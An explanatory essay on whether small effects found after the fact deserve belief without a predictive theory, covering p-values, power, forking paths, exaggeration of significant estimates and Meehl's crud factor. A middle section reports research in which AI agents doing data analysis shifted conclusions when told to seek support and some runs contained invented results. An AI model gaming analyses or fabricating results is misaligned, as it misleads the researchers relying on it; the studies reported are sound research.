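# Whether small effects found after the fact can be trusted without a theory that predicted them

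## What is in dispute, and the statistics needed to follow it

Scientists in many fields publish small differences that they noticed only after collecting the data. Methodologists, who study how research methods work and fail, disagree about what justifies relying on such a difference. They have argued about this mostly in psychology, medicine and genetics. The question now also matters in artificial intelligence, where developers run a new model on a long list of tests and report that it scores a point or two higher than an older one on some of them.

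A study of arm muscles and political opinion shows the difficulty. *The Ancestral Logic of Politics* (Petersen et al., 2013) measured the flexed biceps of 745 men in Argentina, the United States and Denmark, and asked them about their social and economic background and their support for redistributing income and wealth. It reported no significant overall relationship between arm size and support for redistribution. Among richer men, however, the stronger ones opposed redistribution more, and among poorer men the stronger ones supported it more. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (strength) depends on the level of another (wealth). The paper explained the result by natural selection. Animals that fight well claim a larger share of contested resources and weaker animals yield, so if human minds evolved under the same pressure, a strong man should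 press his own interest harder, whether he is rich or poor.

In *The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the theory could have explained almost any result. If stronger men had been more conservative overall, or less, an evolutionary explanation would have been available. If wealth had made no difference, the researchers could have looked at men with and without older siblings. Gelman and Loken did not accuse anyone of hunting for a result. Petersen presents the interaction as a prediction of the animal-conflict model and derives it before introducing the data. The critics therefore claim that the finding is after the fact, but the researchers do not concede this, and a reader who has only the published article cannot really check whether the prediction came before the data.

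Later work has not settled the matter. In *Is sociopolitical egalitarianism related to bodily and facial formidability in men?*, Price, Sheehy-Skeffington and colleagues (2017) tested 171 men, nearly all students at a British university. They again found an interaction between strength and wealth, though in a somewhat different form, and men with more formidable bodies were less egalitarian overall. Ulvgraven (2018), in a news item from Aarhus University, describes a further study by Petersen and a colleague in which men with large upper bodies tended to favour inequality and limited redistribution. This overall link was missing in 2013, yet the explanation again starts from conflict among animals. Gelman and Loken might fairly call that an example of their point. However, pure noise would not be expected to produce links that nearly all run in the same direction. Price and colleagues noted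 that the significant links in earlier studies all ran towards less egalitarianism in more formidable or attractive men, except among Petersen's poorer men.

### Three claims inside one finding

A reader of the 2013 study might now believe at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one. The first is that the effect is not zero, meaning that strength and wealth interact in the population the men came from and not just in the sample. The second is that the effect is about as large as the study estimated. The third is that the study's explanation is correct, in this case that an evolved psychology of fighting produces the effect.

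Evidence for one of these claims can be poor evidence for another. An interaction might exist but be a third of the reported size, or be exactly the reported size but have nothing to do with ancestral combat. For the overall link, Price and colleagues raise the possibility that disliking equality leads men to lift more weights, or that a third trait such as narcissism explains both the attitude and the muscle. Measuring the association more precisely could not rule out either explanation.

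Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019), in *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, draw a related distinction between two levels of inference. On the lower level, researchers reason from their data to a general regularity, and nearly all statistical tools serve this step. On the upper level, they reason from the regularity to a theory, and psychology has far fewer tools for this. A significance test applies only to the lower level, where it most directly tests whether the effect is zero.

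People trained in research nevertheless read all three claims into a significant result. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and clinicians interpret statistics, with more than 15,000 participants in total. Many participants took significance as proof that an effect exists. In one study, psychology students guessed that significant results came with large effects; in another, 35 percent of 418 Spanish academic psychologists agreed that a significant effect is an important one. A survey of authors and journal editors found that their belief in a theory grew with the number of significant results supporting it. The surveys' questions differ too much for the percentages to be compared, and some of the questions were faulty, but the confusion appears in every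 group studied.

### The statistical terms

The effect size is how large a difference or association is, not how sure anyone can be that it isn't zero. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to sampling alone. It shrinks as the sample grows, but halving it takes four times as many participants. In this dispute, a small effect is one about as large as the error in measuring it, or as the incidental differences found between almost any two groups.

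Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, give an example of two results that are the same size but not equally certain. In each of two trials of a treatment, the treated and untreated groups differ by 3. The standard error is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B, which makes the p-value 0.13 in A and 0.003 in B. By the usual convention only B's result is significant, although the estimated effect is the same in both.

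The p-value is the probability of a test result at least as extreme as the observed one, if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. Those assumptions normally include the null hypothesis, that the true effect is zero. Because the calculation assumes the null hypothesis, a p-value of 0.003 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.3 percent chance of being true. Researchers call a p-value significant if it is at or below the significance threshold, a cut-off chosen before the study and usually set at 0.05. That number is only a convention. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* (Chén, Bodelet and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the statistician Ronald Fisher, who thought it a convenient limit because it corresponds to an estimate nearly two standard deviations from zero.

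Power is the probability that a study will get a p-value below the threshold if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80 percent. Even then, as Greenland and colleagues point out, two studies of a real effect will both reach significance only 64 percent of the time, and in about one case in three only one will, so they will appear to contradict each other. Power is much lower for small effects, at about 17 percent with the usual threshold if the true effect equals one standard error. To reach significance, an estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so every significant estimate of that effect is roughly double its true size or more, and a few have the wrong sign.

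In the arm-strength study, strength and wealth separately left some of the variation in men's support for redistribution unexplained. A rough calculation from the test statistics Petersen reports suggests that the interaction between them accounted for about 2 percent of this remaining variation in Denmark, 3 percent in the United States and 7 percent in Argentina. Argentina had the smallest sample and the largest figure, as one would expect if noise had inflated the estimate, though the effect may also differ between the three countries.

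A p-value below 0.05 for men and above it for women does not show that an effect exists in men but not in women, because p-values can differ when effects do not. Greenland and colleagues call comparisons of this kind among the worst distortions in the literature. The researcher has to test the difference between the groups directly, as Petersen and his co-authors did. They found that the interaction was significantly stronger in men than in women in the United States (p = 0.009) and Denmark (p = 0.033), but not in Argentina (p = 0.364). These p-values are one-sided, which means they count only deviations in the expected direction. A two-sided test, which counts deviations in both directions, would double the Danish figure to about 0.066, above the 0.05 threshold. One-sided tests are legitimate for a hypothesis that has a direction, but the critics doubt that this hypothesis had one before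 the data came in.

A hypothesis or analysis is post hoc if someone chose it after seeing the data. Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices left open in collecting, coding, analysing and reporting data, such as which participants to exclude or which survey questions to drop from a scale. Both matter because a p-value assumes, among other things, that nobody picked the analysis for its result. As Gelman and Loken argue in American Scientist, the calculation concerns what would have happened with other data, so it presupposes that the researchers would have run the same analysis on those data. If they would have run a different one, they face the problem of multiple comparisons, which is that the chance of a false finding rises as researchers test more differences, or could have tested more. The problem arises even if they ran only one test. Preregistration is the most direct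 remedy. Researchers publish the hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, so anyone can later compare the plan with the article.

### What counts as a predictive theory

A predictive theory implies, before anyone sees the data, which effect must appear and ideally how large it is. Oberauer and Lewandowsky contrast this with theories that imply only that an effect can occur. Their example is the idea that bodily movements prime abstract concepts, which led researchers to test whether turning a roll of kitchen paper clockwise makes people more open to new experience. A success counts in favor of the theory, but a failure doesn't count against it, because the theory never implied that this movement would affect this concept, and the researchers may reasonably try another. Such a theory helps researchers decide where to search, but it doesn't predict what they will find. Oberauer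 and Lewandowsky still regard the search as respectable work, with the same logic as the hunt for new drugs.

Theories that do require a particular result vary a good deal in how specific that result is. The weakest predict only a direction, such as that stronger men will oppose redistribution more. Since there are two possible directions, and most effects in behavioural data are probably not exactly zero, a guess has roughly an even chance of being right. Petersen's article sets out a more specific prediction, a pattern in which the link between strength and support for redistribution is positive in poor men, negative in rich men and weak or absent in women. If the researchers truly derived all of it beforehand, this pattern was less likely to appear by chance than a single predicted direction. A predicted range would be more specific still, and an exact number would be the most specific,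 for instance that among men one standard deviation above average wealth, each further standard deviation of strength lowers support by 0.2 standard deviations. The animal-conflict model doesn't yield a figure like that.

Formal models tie a theory more closely to its predictions. Oberauer and Lewandowsky cite SIMPLE, a theory of memory whose equations imply that a longer delay between learning a word and recalling it lowers the chance of accurate recall. Later experiments contradicted this prediction, which counted against the theory. *Arrested Theory Development*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, argues that a good theory is hard to vary, so its defenders cannot adapt it to explain whatever happens. By that standard, the timing of a prediction is less important than its rigidity, because a theory that could have explained the opposite result gains little from having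 been written down early.

### The chance that a significant finding is true

One formula ties these terms together. The positive predictive value is the share of statistically significant findings that are true:

positive predictive value = (power × prior) / (power × prior + threshold × (1 − prior))

The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, so power × prior is the proportion of all tests that detect a real effect. The other hypotheses, a share of 1 − prior, are false. A proportion of them equal to the threshold will reach significance anyway, so threshold × (1 − prior) is the proportion of all tests that give a false alarm. The formula divides the first proportion by the sum of the two. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, writes it using R, the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests, where the prior equals R/(R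 + 1). A significant finding is more likely true than false only if power × R exceeds the threshold.

Small effects make a significant finding less likely to be true because, at a given sample size, studies have less power to detect them. Researcher degrees of freedom have the same effect, because when researchers can adjust an analysis until it works, false hypotheses reach significance more often than the stated threshold allows. Ioannidis adds a term for this bias. A hypothesis that follows from a credible theory has a higher prior probability of being true than one drawn from a large pool of possibilities.

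The formula covers only whether an effect exists, not its size or explanation. It also treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.0001 alike, as significant, which discards much of the information in the data. The prior, moreover, is not observed and has to be estimated. For the arm-strength study, one would have to decide which hypotheses belong in the pool (all evolutionary hypotheses about politics, or only those about strength), and the estimate depends on that choice.

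The parties to the dispute rely on different parts of this calculation. Some hold that a small effect found after the fact deserves little belief unless a theory predicted it. Others hold that researchers can do without such a theory if they fix their analyses beforehand, correct for the number of comparisons and repeat the study on new data. A third group holds that the support data give a hypothesis depends on how much better it accounts for them than its rivals do, not on when someone thought of it.

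## How flexible analysis turns noise into small findings

All three groups accept the same account of how chance produces findings, and it starts from simple arithmetic. If the true effect is zero, a test at the 5 percent level comes out non-significant 95 percent of the time. Two independent tests both come out non-significant with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, so the chance that at least one of them gives a false positive is nearly 10 percent. For k independent tests the chance is

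1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

Szucs (2016), in *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N*, puts the chance of at least one false positive at 23 percent for five independent tests at the 0.05 level and 40 percent for ten. With twenty tests, the chance is 64 percent.

Tests on the same people are seldom fully independent. The more they overlap, the more slowly the chance of a false positive rises with each added test, but it still rises. Szucs simulated a researcher who, after the main hypothesis has failed, splits the participants by another trait, such as high or low IQ, and compares the two groups. When the traits had nothing to do with the outcome, 22 percent of the simulated studies contained a significant difference with five traits to try, and 40 percent did with ten.

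He also tried traits that had a real but negligible correlation (r = 0.05) with the outcome. In samples of 1,000, more than 20 percent of single comparisons reached significance, and a researcher with ten such traits to choose from was practically certain to find something. Strictly speaking, these are not false positives, because the correlation exists. But knowing a participant's trait would barely help predict the outcome, so a larger sample alone does not make such a finding informative.

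Differences that arise by chance also have a typical size. If twenty differences are all noise with the same standard error, the largest in a given direction averages about 1.9 standard errors. Anyone who searches through them will therefore tend to find a difference that is close to the significance threshold and not much larger than the error in measuring it.

### One test, chosen after a look at the data

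Researchers who hear this arithmetic often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one test. Gelman and Loken wrote *The garden of forking paths* (2013), the paper behind their American Scientist article, to answer that reply. They distinguish four procedures, using y for the data, T for the test statistic, and φ for the choices that make up the researcher degrees of freedom.

1. One fixed test, T(y). There is only one way to run it.
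2. One preregistered test, T(y; φ). Many versions exist, but the researcher picks one before seeing the data.
3. One data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)). The researcher runs a single test, but would have run a different one if the data had looked different.
4. Fishing, T(y; φ_best(y)). The researcher runs many tests and reports the best.

Gelman and Loken think most of the researchers they criticise run data-dependent tests. Those researchers take the criticism as an accusation of fishing, deny it, and conclude that their tests were as good as preregistered ones.

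An invented study shows how flexible analysis can turn noise into a finding. A researcher gives Democrats and Republicans a short mathematics test whose problems concern either health care or the military. She expects Democrats to do better on the health-care problems and Republicans on the military ones. If the pattern appears only among men, she can say that men are more ideological; if it appears only among women, she can say that women are more sensitive to context. It might also appear only among men whose interviewer was a woman. Her participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale from one party to the other, so she also has to decide who counts as a Democrat and what to do with the independents. The pattern would support her hypothesis in any of these subgroups and under any of these classifications.

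Now suppose that context affects nobody, and that she has equal numbers of men and women. She looks at the averages, sees that the expected pattern is stronger in one sex, and tests only that group, using a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Her test is significant whenever a test of either sex would have been, so her chance of a false positive is 9.75 percent, the same as if she had tested both and reported the better result. Running only one test does not lower that chance, because she used the averages to choose the group. If she had also been willing to split the sample by the interviewer's sex and test the most promising of the four groups, the chance would have been 18.5 percent.

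The arm-strength study may include choices of this kind. According to its supplementary material, which Gelman and Loken quote, the interaction was not significant among the Americans when the researchers used the Danish scale of support for redistribution. It became significant after they dropped two items that correlated poorly with the others. Dropping unreliable items is normal practice, and that may be the only reason they did it. But a reader can't tell whether they would have dropped the items if the full scale had already given a significant result.

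Two other studies, published in the same psychology journal in the same year, started from very similar ideas about fertility but analyzed it differently. Beall and Tracy reported that women at peak fertility were three times more likely to wear red or pink. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius reported that ovulation made single women more liberal and married women more conservative. Beall and Tracy defined peak fertility as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle and compared it with all other days, while Durante's team compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. The studies also differed in whether they reported one effect across all women or opposite effects in two groups. Each set of choices looks reasonable in isolation, and each produced a statistically significant result.

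Beall and Tracy replied that they had run their studies to test one specific hypothesis, and that days 6 to 14 were standard in their field. Gelman and Loken accepted the pair's account of their motives, but answered that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. For example, a difference in pink alone, or in red alone, would also have confirmed the theory.

Nobody can check what researchers would have done with data they never saw, and Gelman and Loken admit that criticising them for it may seem unfair. They reply that anyone who relies on a p-value has already accepted this kind of reasoning, because a p-value also depends on data that did not occur. That seems right, but it shows only that the published p-value overstates the evidence, not by how much or that the effect is absent. There is also no obvious correction to apply, since a correction for multiple comparisons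 requires the number of comparisons, which is unknown here.

### What a few ordinary choices add up to

When the choices are known, a simulation can measure how much they raise the false-positive rate. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, using a basic design of two conditions with 20 observations each. They left one or more common choices open, ran 15,000 simulations for each set of open choices, and counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant.

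| Choice left open | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two correlated outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Whether to adjust for gender, or test its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Which of three conditions to compare | 12.6% | 2.8% |
| Outcomes and added observations | 14.4% | 3.3% |
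| Outcomes, added observations and gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

No single choice does much more than double the error rate, which may be why researchers regard them as harmless. But the four choices together make a false positive more likely than not. Even at a stricter threshold of 0.01, more than a fifth of the simulated experiments produced a false positive when all four were available.

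Adding observations produces more false positives the more often the researcher checks the results. Someone who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests again after each new one and stops at significance or at 50 will find an effect 22 percent of the time even when none exists. Simmons and his co-authors cite a survey in which about 70 percent of behavioural scientists admitted using interim results to decide when to stop. Replacing apparent outliers can produce even more false positives. Szucs took simulated samples of 16, replaced the participant with the lowest score with a new one drawn at random, and tested again. After four such replacements, about 40 percent of the samples gave a significant result.

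The 61 percent figure describes a researcher who would try every combination and report any that worked. Nobody knows how common such researchers are, and the simulation doesn't measure this. But the formula for positive predictive value shows roughly how much damage they could do. If one tested hypothesis in ten is true and power is 80 percent, then 64 percent of significant findings are true when researchers keep the false-positive rate at 5 percent. If that rate is 60.7 percent instead, about 15 percent are true, even if we generously assume that the same flexibility lets researchers detect every real effect.

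Simmons and his co-authors also produced a false finding with real participants. Their first write-up described 20 undergraduates who listened either to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or to an instrumental track, and then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for father's age, the Beatles listeners were nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). According to the complete write-up, there were 34 students and a third song, and the researchers analyzed the data after roughly every ten participants, with no plan for when to stop. They had also asked about mother's age, political orientation, the square root of 100 and several other things. Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference was 0.9 years and far from significant (p = 0.33).

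The short write-up contains only true statements and met the reporting standards of the time. Readers reject the finding only because they already know that a song can't change anyone's date of birth. Nobody has such firm knowledge about most small effects in psychology, so readers couldn't tell from a short write-up whether the finding was true.

### Why significant estimates of small effects are too large

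Even a single test, fixed in advance and run exactly as planned, can mislead if the effect is small and only significant results receive attention. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, calculated how large this problem is. If the true effect and the standard error are both 1 point, for example, an estimate is significant only if it is about double the true effect or more, or has the wrong sign.

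For estimates that follow a normal distribution, the probability of passing is

power = [1 − Φ(1.96 − D/s)] + Φ(−1.96 − D/s)

where D is the true effect, s is the standard error, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The term in square brackets is the chance of a significant estimate with the right sign, and the last term is the chance of one with the wrong sign. With D and s both equal to 1, these come to 16.9 percent and 0.15 percent. The second divided by the sum of the two is the share of significant estimates with the wrong sign, a little under 1 percent. Gelman and Carlin call this the Type S error rate, with S for sign. They also calculate an exaggeration ratio, which is the average size of a significant estimate divided by the true effect. Here it is about 2.5.

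The exaggeration shrinks as power increases. At 80 percent power, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, and significant estimates are on average only 12 percent too large. Gelman and Carlin say that exaggeration becomes serious when power falls below about 50 percent. Wrong signs become common only when power falls below about 10 percent.

Some published studies appear to be too small to measure the effects they report. In a survey of 2,972 people, Kanazawa (2007) found that 56 percent of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48 percent for everyone else. This difference of 8 percentage points had a p-value of 0.015, which implies a standard error of 3.3 points. But research on the sex ratio at birth has mostly found differences of 2 points or less, with up to 3 under famine and poverty. Gelman and Carlin expect any true effect of attractiveness to be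 well under 1 point. If it were a full point, a significant result from this survey would have a 19 percent chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold. If it were 0.3 points, the chance of a wrong sign would be about 40 percent and the exaggeration 25-fold. Measuring an effect of 0.1 points would take at least a million participants.

The same calculation applies to the study of ovulation and voting by Durante and her co-authors, who reported a difference of 17 percentage points with a standard error of about 8. In polls during that presidential campaign, support for Barack Obama stayed within a 7-point range, so Gelman and Carlin consider a true difference of 2 points near the upper end of what is plausible. If the true difference was 2 points, the study had 6 percent power, and a significant result would on average be almost ten times too large. In both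 examples, Gelman and Carlin ignored multiple comparisons and accepted the published p-values.

These calculations depend heavily on the assumed true effect. Someone who believed that beautiful parents have 8 points more daughters would calculate only modest exaggeration. Gelman and Carlin therefore insist that the assumption come from outside the study, because using an estimate already selected for statistical significance will make the study look better than it was. In the sex-ratio case, the outside information was a record of how large such effects usually are, which a critic could use without any theory of why attractive people might have more daughters. Where a field has no such record, Gelman and Carlin suggest trying a wide range of effects, which gives a less precise answer.

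Gelman doesn't use the method much. In *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), he explained that he recommends it to others but would rather not summarise results by their significance, which would leave no selection for significance to correct for. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since Gelman and Carlin's 2014 article had urged researchers to do these calculations both before and after collecting their data. Gelman's preference doesn't affect the mathematics. As long as journals and readers prefer significant results, the significant estimates of small effects will be too large.

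### One dataset, many analysts

Gelman and Loken had to imagine what researchers would have done differently. Other researchers have since given many analysts the same data and question and compared their answers. These studies show how many defensible analyses exist, but not how any one team would have analyzed different data.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) summarise the main examples in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they are, and nine did not. Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 teams the same question about immigration policy, and the teams' estimates varied substantially. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) found similar variation in brain imaging, where data go through many processing steps before anyone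 tests a hypothesis.

The twenty-to-nine split probably makes the teams that analyzed the referee data look further apart than they were, because it records only which teams reached significance, not how large a bias each estimated. But when an effect is small, a slight shift in the estimate is enough to change the published conclusion.

Studies with human teams take months or years to organise. Bertran and his co-authors replaced the teams with AI agents, language models that write and run their own code over many steps without supervision. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and an exact definition of the quantity to estimate, and made all other decisions itself. The three datasets were the referee data, a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. The researchers used four models and five sets of instructions, ranging from describing the hypothesis as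 implausible to openly encouraging a search for a significant result. A further model checked each run and rejected those with invented results or invalid methods. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed.

Among the runs that passed the check, estimates from the election data still ranged from negative to positive. The share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 percentage points on the election data, and by 66 on the programming trial, between the most sceptical instructions and the most confirmation-seeking ones. Most of that shift came from telling the agents to look for support. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The check was imperfect, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried it out and was also one of the four models under test, and a run could pass with a weaker analysis than the others.

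In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave their agents personas with particular beliefs, and agents with different personas often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had analysed, the agents reproduced 72 percent of the gap between the estimates of human teams with different ideologies. Bertran and his co-authors, however, remark that analysts' prior beliefs were not strongly associated with their results in the studies by Silberzahn and Breznau. It is therefore still unclear how far human analysts find what they believe. Of the agents' reports, 86 percent passed a review by AI and 78 percent satisfied a majority of human experts. Apparently, even a careful reviewer cannot tell from the final report alone whether the analyst was seeking a particular conclusion.

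Some of this dispersion comes from measuring different things rather than from noise. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) describes a pilot in which 150 agents, running on two of Anthropic's Claude models, studied trends in the same New York Stock Exchange data. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1 percent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6 percent. Both can be correct, because the value of trading can rise while the number of shares falls. For each hypothesis, one choice explained more of the variation between agents than any other, up to 95 percent. This kind of disagreement comes from a vague question, so more data won't remove it. A theory that specifies which quantity matters would, and so would simply deciding what to measure.

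### Choices made before the analysis begins

Researchers now often have a language model sort texts into categories, a job that trained assistants used to do. They then run their statistics on the labels. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how much the conclusions depend on the choice of model and the wording of its instructions (the prompt). They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets in published social science and had 18 models label the texts, with at least five reasonable prompts for each task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They also tested each hypothesis with human labels, and counted the model-based conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human-based one.

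The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. These figures average two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and one for those where they showed none. Random guessing, with "no difference" as half of the guesses, would be wrong about 63 percent of the time on the same measure. The more common mistake was to miss a real difference. Even when a model found a real difference with the right sign, its estimate of the size was off by 41 to 77 percent on average. The models, which include OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, are no longer among the strongest. Better models made fewer errors, so the rates may be lower today.

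A researcher who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68 percent of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. Researchers choose the model and prompt before the statistical analysis, so preregistering the test would not prevent this unless the plan also fixed both choices.

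Wrong conclusions were most frequent for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05, where the error rate approached 70 percent. This is partly because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion even if the estimate has hardly changed. Small effects in modest samples tend to have p-values near 0.05. Of the variation in errors that Baumann and his co-authors could explain, the nature of the task accounted for 21 percent and prompt wording for under 1 percent, so careful prompting would not have helped much.

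With only 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10 percent, compared with 30 to 40 percent when researchers mixed human and model labels without a statistical correction. But a sample of 100 texts has too little statistical power to detect most small differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, about 20 percent of the conclusions were wrong.

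## The view that a finding needs a theory that predicted it

The case for requiring a predictive theory starts from an argument by Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also wrote on the philosophy of science. Collecting more data is the usual remedy for noisy findings, but in much of psychology a larger sample also makes it easier for a bad theory to pass its test. Meehl called this a methodological paradox in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), because in physics better measurement makes a bad theory more likely to fail.

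### Why better measurement makes some tests easier

Physical theories typically predict a number. Suppose a worthless theory predicts a value of 10, and the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. If an instrument can detect any discrepancy larger than 2, the theory has a one in five chance of passing the test, because the true value may lie between 8 and 12. An instrument ten times as precise cuts that chance to one in fifty, so a theory that passes the more precise test deserves more belief. Gelman's blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026) gives planetary orbits as an example. Better data ruled out Copernicus's circles and later Kepler's ellipses, and astronomers learned something each time.

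Psychological theories more often predict only a direction, for instance that girls will score higher than boys on some test. The researcher then tries to reject the null hypothesis that girls do not score higher. Meehl argued that two groups practically never have exactly the same average, because a test score depends on many causes, which would all have to be equal in the two groups or cancel out perfectly. One group therefore scores higher, and a large enough sample will show which.

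Meehl then imagined two urns, one full of theories and the other full of experiments. Someone draws one of each at random and declares that the theory predicts a higher score in the experimental group. The theory has nothing to do with the experiment, yet this prediction is right half the time. In a small study the difference often fails to reach significance, so the theory's chance of success is well below one half, but that chance approaches one half as the study grows. Meehl compared such a success to correctly forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

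Suppose a theory has an even chance of being true, and a true theory always gets the direction right. A correct prediction in a very large study raises the theory's probability only from 50 to 67 percent, because a false theory would also get the direction right half the time. Correctly predicting a number that a false theory would match one time in fifty would raise it to 98 percent. The directional test is still informative, since a large sample would also reveal a wrong prediction, but passing it can never give a theory much support.

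Failed predictions often do a theory little harm either. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, imagined a study of whether introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. The experimenter falsely tells students that they have failed an exam, asks them to make up stories about some pictures, and scores the stories for a wish for company. If the predicted difference does not appear, the theory may be wrong, but so may the study's other assumptions. The bad grade may have made good students angry instead of anxious, or the stories may be a poor measure of what people want. Meehl thought these assumptions about as doubtful as the theory, so a researcher can reasonably blame them instead. He had already described the outcome in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978), where he wrote that nobody refutes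 or confirms theories in these fields, and people eventually lose interest in them.

Published psychology studies support nearly all of their hypotheses, according to *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022). The crude directional test cannot explain this record by itself, because under the urn model worthless theories would fail at least half the time, even with perfect measurement. Haeffel concludes from large replication projects that the literature favours positive findings, and the flexible analyses described in the previous section would help to produce them.

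### Real correlations without a theory

Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the small but real correlations between almost all variables in behavioural data. He had seen them in a questionnaire that the University of Minnesota gave to 57,000 high school seniors in 1966. He and a colleague, David Lykken, compared the answers on 15 variables, such as father's occupation, birth order, religion and leisure activities, and found that all 105 pairs were significantly related. When they counted each activity and school club separately, they had 45 variables and 990 pairs, of which 92 percent were significantly related. For example, 83 percent of Baptists said they enjoyed dancing, against 68 percent of Lutherans, and Methodists were nearly twice as likely as Baptists to plan a career as a conservationist.

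Meehl and Lykken found that more than 900 of 990 pairs were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce about 50. The crud factor is therefore a claim about real correlations, which would appear again in another sample of the same size. Social class, sex, upbringing and genes influence nearly everything people report about themselves, and these influences are connected. Preregistration would not remove such correlations, and correcting for multiple comparisons would remove few in a sample this large. A researcher could pick pairs of variables at random, attach a theory to each pair, and assemble an impressive list of successful predictions.

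A correlation of 0.01 is significant among 57,000 people, so the survey does not show that these correlations are large. Some psychologists concluded that the problem is limited to enormous samples. Meehl replied that the scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40, although its designers built them to detect quite different disorders. Part of that correlation may come from the scales' shared format, since people's scores on similar kinds of test tend to correlate whatever the tests measure.

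He then worked out what the crud factor would do to an ordinary study if unrelated traits correlated at 0.30 on average.

1. A researcher divides people at the median of one trait. The upper half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and the lower half 0.8 below it, so the groups are 1.6 apart.
2. With a correlation of 0.30, the groups will differ on a second trait by 0.30 × 1.6 = 0.48 standard deviations.
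3. In the journals Meehl looked through, a typical group had 37 people. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.24, so the expected difference is about two standard errors.
4. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires 1.65 standard errors. About 64 percent of such studies will reach it if the researcher has guessed the right direction.
5. A theory with no truth in it gives the right direction half the time, so it succeeds in about 32 percent of studies.

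That is six or seven times the 5 percent that the significance threshold might seem to imply. The result depends on the assumed 0.30, but it doesn't require a very large sample or flexible analysis.

In 1967 Meehl thought that even experiments suffered from a milder form of this problem, since almost any treatment slightly changes people's attention or arousal. By 1990 he had limited the argument mainly to correlational studies, because random assignment breaks the link between a treatment and the participants' backgrounds. He also included experiments whose conclusion depends on an interaction between the treatment and a trait that participants bring with them. Lykken thought limiting the argument in this way was too cautious.

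These limits clearly apply to the study of arm strength and politics, because the researchers assigned neither the men's strength nor their wealth. Its prediction was at least harder to satisfy than a prediction of a single direction, because Petersen and his co-authors expected the same interaction in three countries. If background correlations were independent from country to country, a worthless theory would get all three directions right one time in eight. But the same background causes may operate in Argentina, Denmark and the United States, in which case the second and third countries add much less evidence.

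### How large the crud factor is

Meehl admitted that nobody had accurate information about the average size of the crud factor in any field. Ferguson and Heene (2021), in *Providing a Lower-Bound Estimate for Psychology's Crud Factor*, tried to estimate its minimum size in research on aggression. In two large samples, they examined correlations between problem behaviour and variables with little theoretical connection to it. They recommended that researchers not read correlations below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis. At 0.10, one variable accounts for 1 percent of the variation in the other.

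Another indication comes from *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology*, a survey of correlations in published articles. Ignoring sign, the middle 95 percent of the non-significant correlations lay between 0 and 0.21, and their average was larger than sampling error alone would produce. This could be due to background correlations, or to effects of genuine interest that the studies were too small to detect. Authors often interpret significant correlations of 0.1 to 0.2, even though many correlations reported as null results are at least as large.

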